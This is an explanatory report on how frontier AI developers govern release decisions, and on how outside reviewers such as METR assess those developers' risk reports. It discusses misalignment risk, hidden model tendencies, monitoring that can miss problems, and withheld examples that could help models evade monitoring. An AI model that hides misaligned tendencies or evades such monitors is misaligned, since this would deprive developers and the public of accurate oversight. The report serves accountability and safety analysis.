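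### Who prepares, advises and decides

OpenAI gives the clearest account of the steps. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" made the final decision together. Before going ahead, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who appoint some of the directors. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now bases its case on regular risk reports. The responsible scaling officer is Sam McCandlish, a company co-founder.

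The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leaves the decision to a corporate governance body. An earlier version named three councils that might fill this role, but joined them with "and/or", so it did not specify which of them would approve a given model.

The table also draws on the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal duties.

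| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares the case | Staff, in a risk report covering several months | Staff who test the model and propose safeguards | Staff, in a safety case for each dangerous capability level the model reaches |
| Advises | Internal reviewers; outside evaluators for some reports | Safety Advisory Group; outside experts if OpenAI asks them | Internal and, where appropriate, outside experts |
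| Decides | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer (2025 policy) | Chief executive or a delegate | A corporate governance body |
| Can object | Staff, anonymously; the board and the Trust, once informed | Staff, through a complaints procedure; the board, which can reverse a decision | The governance body, by finding the safety case inadequate |
| Measurable threshold | Whether AI has doubled the pace of research, though staff have to estimate this | Test scores, fixed in advance, that suggest a model may have reached a new risk tier | Test results that warn of an approaching capability level |
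| Judgement | Whether the arguments show that the overall risk is low | Whether the model has reached the tier, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Whether the safety case is adequate |
| Published | Risk report, with redactions | Reports on each model; a log of changes to the governance framework | Reports on each model |

The public therefore learns which offices take part, but little about how any single decision was made. For a release, the seven-field case record described earlier would show what the leaders had read, what each thought before the discussion, how long they had, and whether they could still have delayed the launch. The published reports mostly cover the model version, the decision and the reasons. Neither of OpenAI's frameworks commits the company to disclose when its leaders reject the advisory group's recommendation. If they overruled the group's objection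 to a release, outsiders would probably learn of it only from a leak or a resignation.

### Where the numbers stop

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into tiers. A model reaches the top tier for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. To apply this threshold, someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened".

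OpenAI sets in advance the level of test performance that would indicate a model may have reached a new tier. A low score can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score does not prove that the model has it, so OpenAI also considers other evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model. The final determination "reflects a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. This is a sensible precaution, but outsiders could hold OpenAI to it more easily if it were a rule.

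OpenAI applied the criterion in September 2026, announcing in *Path to Astra* that it believed its Astra model met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold. Astra was the first model the company had placed at that level. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the designation requires safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release.

The next step, deciding whether the safeguards are good enough, involves fewer numbers. OpenAI's governance framework covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, but it sets no probability above which OpenAI must hold a model back. Two conscientious committees could agree that a model had, say, a one in 10,000 chance of causing such an incident and still disagree about releasing it. They might also disagree about the chance, since the safety researchers in Baig and colleagues'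 study rarely agreed about ordinary proposals.

Exact thresholds also become outdated quickly. OpenAI has described its original framework, written largely in December 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Similarly, the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate research have "saturated", meaning that models now score too high for the tests to distinguish more capable models from less capable ones.

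### Safety cases and staged reviews

If thresholds cannot settle the matter, a developer can write out its full argument that a model is safe enough and let others look for holes in it. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power call such an argument a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, defines safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) on their most advanced models. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is harder for engineers to predict than that of a wing or a reactor.

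OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, describes how the company has put part of this into practice. OpenAI has introduced safety cases and divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI staff, and release. A model needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next.

The stages are useful because a mistake affects different people at each one. A reviewer who approves internal use has to consider what the model could do inside the company, perhaps while helping to build its successor, and one who approves release also has to consider millions of people outside the company. Separate reviews also produce a dated decision at each stage, so an investigator could later find out what the company knew when it first let employees use a model.

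Outsiders see the last of these decisions most clearly, because a release is public, but the earlier ones can go unnoticed. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that a model may already be in use inside a company while the public record covers only earlier generations. If OpenAI published the date and outcome of each review, even some months late, outsiders could at least see how long its staff had used a model before anyone else heard of it.

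### The EU code and California's law

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. Developers can sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed.

The chapter requires signatories to allocate responsibility for four tasks: overseeing how the company manages severe risks, managing those risks, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and checking independently that the arrangements work. For example, a board committee might do the overseeing and internal auditors the independent checks. This resembles the statements of responsibilities in UK finance, except that no regulator has to approve the people responsible.

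Before releasing a model, a signatory also has to send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In it, the company must justify accepting the risks, describe foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification, and explain how it decided to proceed, including whether outsiders had any input. This comes closer to a case record than anything the AI Act requires for hiring tools. But the company has to publish only a summary, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks.

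OpenAI's governance framework, its public summary of the arrangements, makes OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for compliance in the EU and has that subsidiary's board oversee the risks "for EU purposes". The details of who decides on deployment appear only in an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework*, which gives the decision to the leadership of the whole company. Neither document makes clear whether the Irish directors could stop a release that the chief executive had approved. Outsiders would need to know this to hold the overseers to account, since oversight without that power could amount only to receiving reports.

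California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risks and which internal governance practices ensure that staff follow the framework. The framework must also explain how they review their risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. If they change the framework significantly, they must publish the changes and their reasons within 30 days. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

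SB 53 does not require a developer to name the person who made a decision or to record dissent. The developer may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. It sends summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services rather than to the public.

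California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. This gives published promises some force, but it also gives cautious developers a reason to promise little. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" that "contains no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the document by saying that the company needs flexibility. Both may be right, since a company can sincerely want room to adapt and still write a legal document that outsiders can hardly enforce.

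### The White House deadlines

The American federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement an accord that companies signed with President Trump in September.

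The companies will therefore have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor can start by finding out how a company makes decisions, but can't certify that its controls are adequate until someone defines "adequate". If each company uses its own criteria, a clean audit could mean something different at each of the six. The companies also choose their auditors, so outsiders will want to know who can dismiss an auditor and whether the findings will be public.

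Ajeya Cotra, who carries out such investigations at the evaluation organisation METR, raised a similar objection before the White House set its deadlines. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because developers' safety claims are too general to prove or disprove. Cotra thinks that outside investigators should first produce evidence, as scientists would, about the risks and how well companies manage them, and that shared standards can follow from that evidence.

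### METR reads Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit, has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety reports. Its October 2026 review shows how much an outsider can do with a developer's account of its reasoning.

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers February to July. In the part on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, Anthropic sets out an argument in eight numbered claims. It argues, for example, that its models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low", and that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting everything a model does is "very unlikely". The report also includes Claude's own review of the assessment. Anthropic raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in the previous report to "low".

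An argument in numbered claims is much easier to criticise than a bare assurance, because a critic can accept one claim and reject the next. But readers can interpret words such as "unlikely" very differently. Anthropic's staff and a reviewer might both accept that something is "very unlikely" while one is thinking of a 1 in 20 chance and the other of a 1 in 1,000 chance.

For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which includes material missing from the public one. They called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on that document. METR had more material for its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), because Anthropic supplied both the redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material.

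Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After receiving the company's comments, METR made minor changes and reported that none of its conclusions changed. Readers cannot verify this themselves, although a reviewer that wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have published these findings.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than that Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. That reason weakens with every improvement in the models, whereas a safeguard may keep working with the next one. Under the EU code, a developer that relied on limited capability would have to describe the conditions under which this justification would fail, and an outsider could then check whether a later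 model met them.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. An override log that nobody has checked against planted errors has the same weakness, because finding no problems is reassuring only if the method would probably have found any that existed.

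Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a one in ten chance of having a dangerous hidden tendency, and that the tests for it never raise a false alarm. If the tests would detect the tendency nine times in ten, a clean result reduces the chance to about 1%. If they would detect it only three times in ten, the chance is still about 7%. The developer could report the same clean result in both cases, so a reader also needs evidence of how well the tests work, such as whether they can find a fault that researchers have deliberately trained into a model.

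The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since a detailed account of something that monitoring missed could help others evade it, but the omission made the monitoring look better than it was.

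SB 53 requires developers to describe their redactions, but that rule might not have exposed this. A company can truthfully write that it removed security-sensitive examples without mentioning that they were also unflattering. It would be more useful for the company to state whether the missing material makes the conclusion more or less convincing, and for an outside reviewer who had read the full text to confirm that statement. This would reveal no technical details and would give the public some of the benefit of graded access.

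### Right answer, weak evidence

METR had reached a similarly split verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research was very low (METR, 2026). It agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic's report did not support it. Part of the report's evidence came from a survey of staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and broad answer categories, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone, but that it was persuaded by other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated research in a key field.

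The decision-makers did not have that later evidence when they released the model, so a good outcome cannot show that they decided well. METR needed the report to identify the flaws in the survey.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but now found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa reports that in the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". The central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report that one indicator implied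 a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two. But a reader of the public version could easily have assumed that Anthropic was well short of doubling its pace, when the company thought it plausible that it had passed that point. When a criterion contains a number, the published record should give the company's estimate and its range, not only whether the company thinks it is above or below that number.

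### The case for discretion

Developers have reasonable arguments for keeping some freedom and some secrets. Nobody has a reliable method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might escape human control, and OpenAI's experience with its 2023 framework suggests that precise rules can become outdated within three years. A company bound to such a rule might delay a harmless model, or release a dangerous one because it passed the wrong test. Amodei argues that Anthropic influences the industry by showing that a leading company can develop AI responsibly, and that this works much better if the company stays among the leaders. On this view, if Anthropic committed to stopping unilaterally, it could lose that influence without making anyone else stop.

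Anthropic has a safety argument for confidentiality as well as a commercial one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how far AI was speeding up the company's work. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious concern for anyone who worries that AI is advancing too fast, because publishing a method that doubles the pace of research could help every competitor to use it. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

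The developers also disclose more than they used to. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists sections of the August report in which Anthropic describes its own lapses, despite the risk of embarrassment. In one case, it trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run.

### The critics' reply

Calvin objects that discretion can weaken a promise just when the promise becomes hard to keep. Calvin writes that the current Responsible Scaling Policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" if the company cannot provide enough assurance about the risk. The frameworks are meant to bind a company in advance, much as a stated reason commits a hiring manager to treat the next applicant the same way. If leaders can rewrite the criterion when a model is about to fail it, they have committed themselves to very little. California requires developers to publish and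 justify changes, which does not prevent such a rewrite but makes it visible and gives critics a text to quote.

On confidentiality, Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable but argues that secrecy slows the spread of good safety methods. Companies find it socially and legally difficult to share details with competitors in private, so they learn about one another's safety work mainly from what each publishes. Cotra adds that scientists outside the industry would make different trade-offs between safety and speed, because they have less to gain from going faster, and that readers need to see the evidence to judge whether an evaluator is competent.

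This reply only partly answers Anthropic's concern, because evidence of how fast research is going can also reveal how to speed it up. But it applies well to facts about who decided and how. A competitor gains nothing useful from learning that two members of a safety committee objected to a release, or that the committee received the test results a day before it met. Redaction on the scale of November's is also avoidable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR could state that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

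Other critics doubt that a reviewer like METR can be a check at all. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and could lose any authority it has if Anthropic chose to take it away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

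Anthropic had engaged the October reviewers under older, narrower terms. Akinai (2026), in the Japanese outlet *Nihon Jiji Shimbun*, reported that the company announced better terms on 15 October, five days before the review appeared. It had begun to give six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment team, and it could not veto publication of their risk analysis. OpenAI has admitted METR and three other organisations, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. These changes address access and part of the problem of independence, but they do not address Gyges's point about authority.

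METR published its October review more than two months after Anthropic's report and about three months after the period the report covered. It could tell the public that the report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, but it had no power to make Anthropic supply better evidence before training or releasing the next model.
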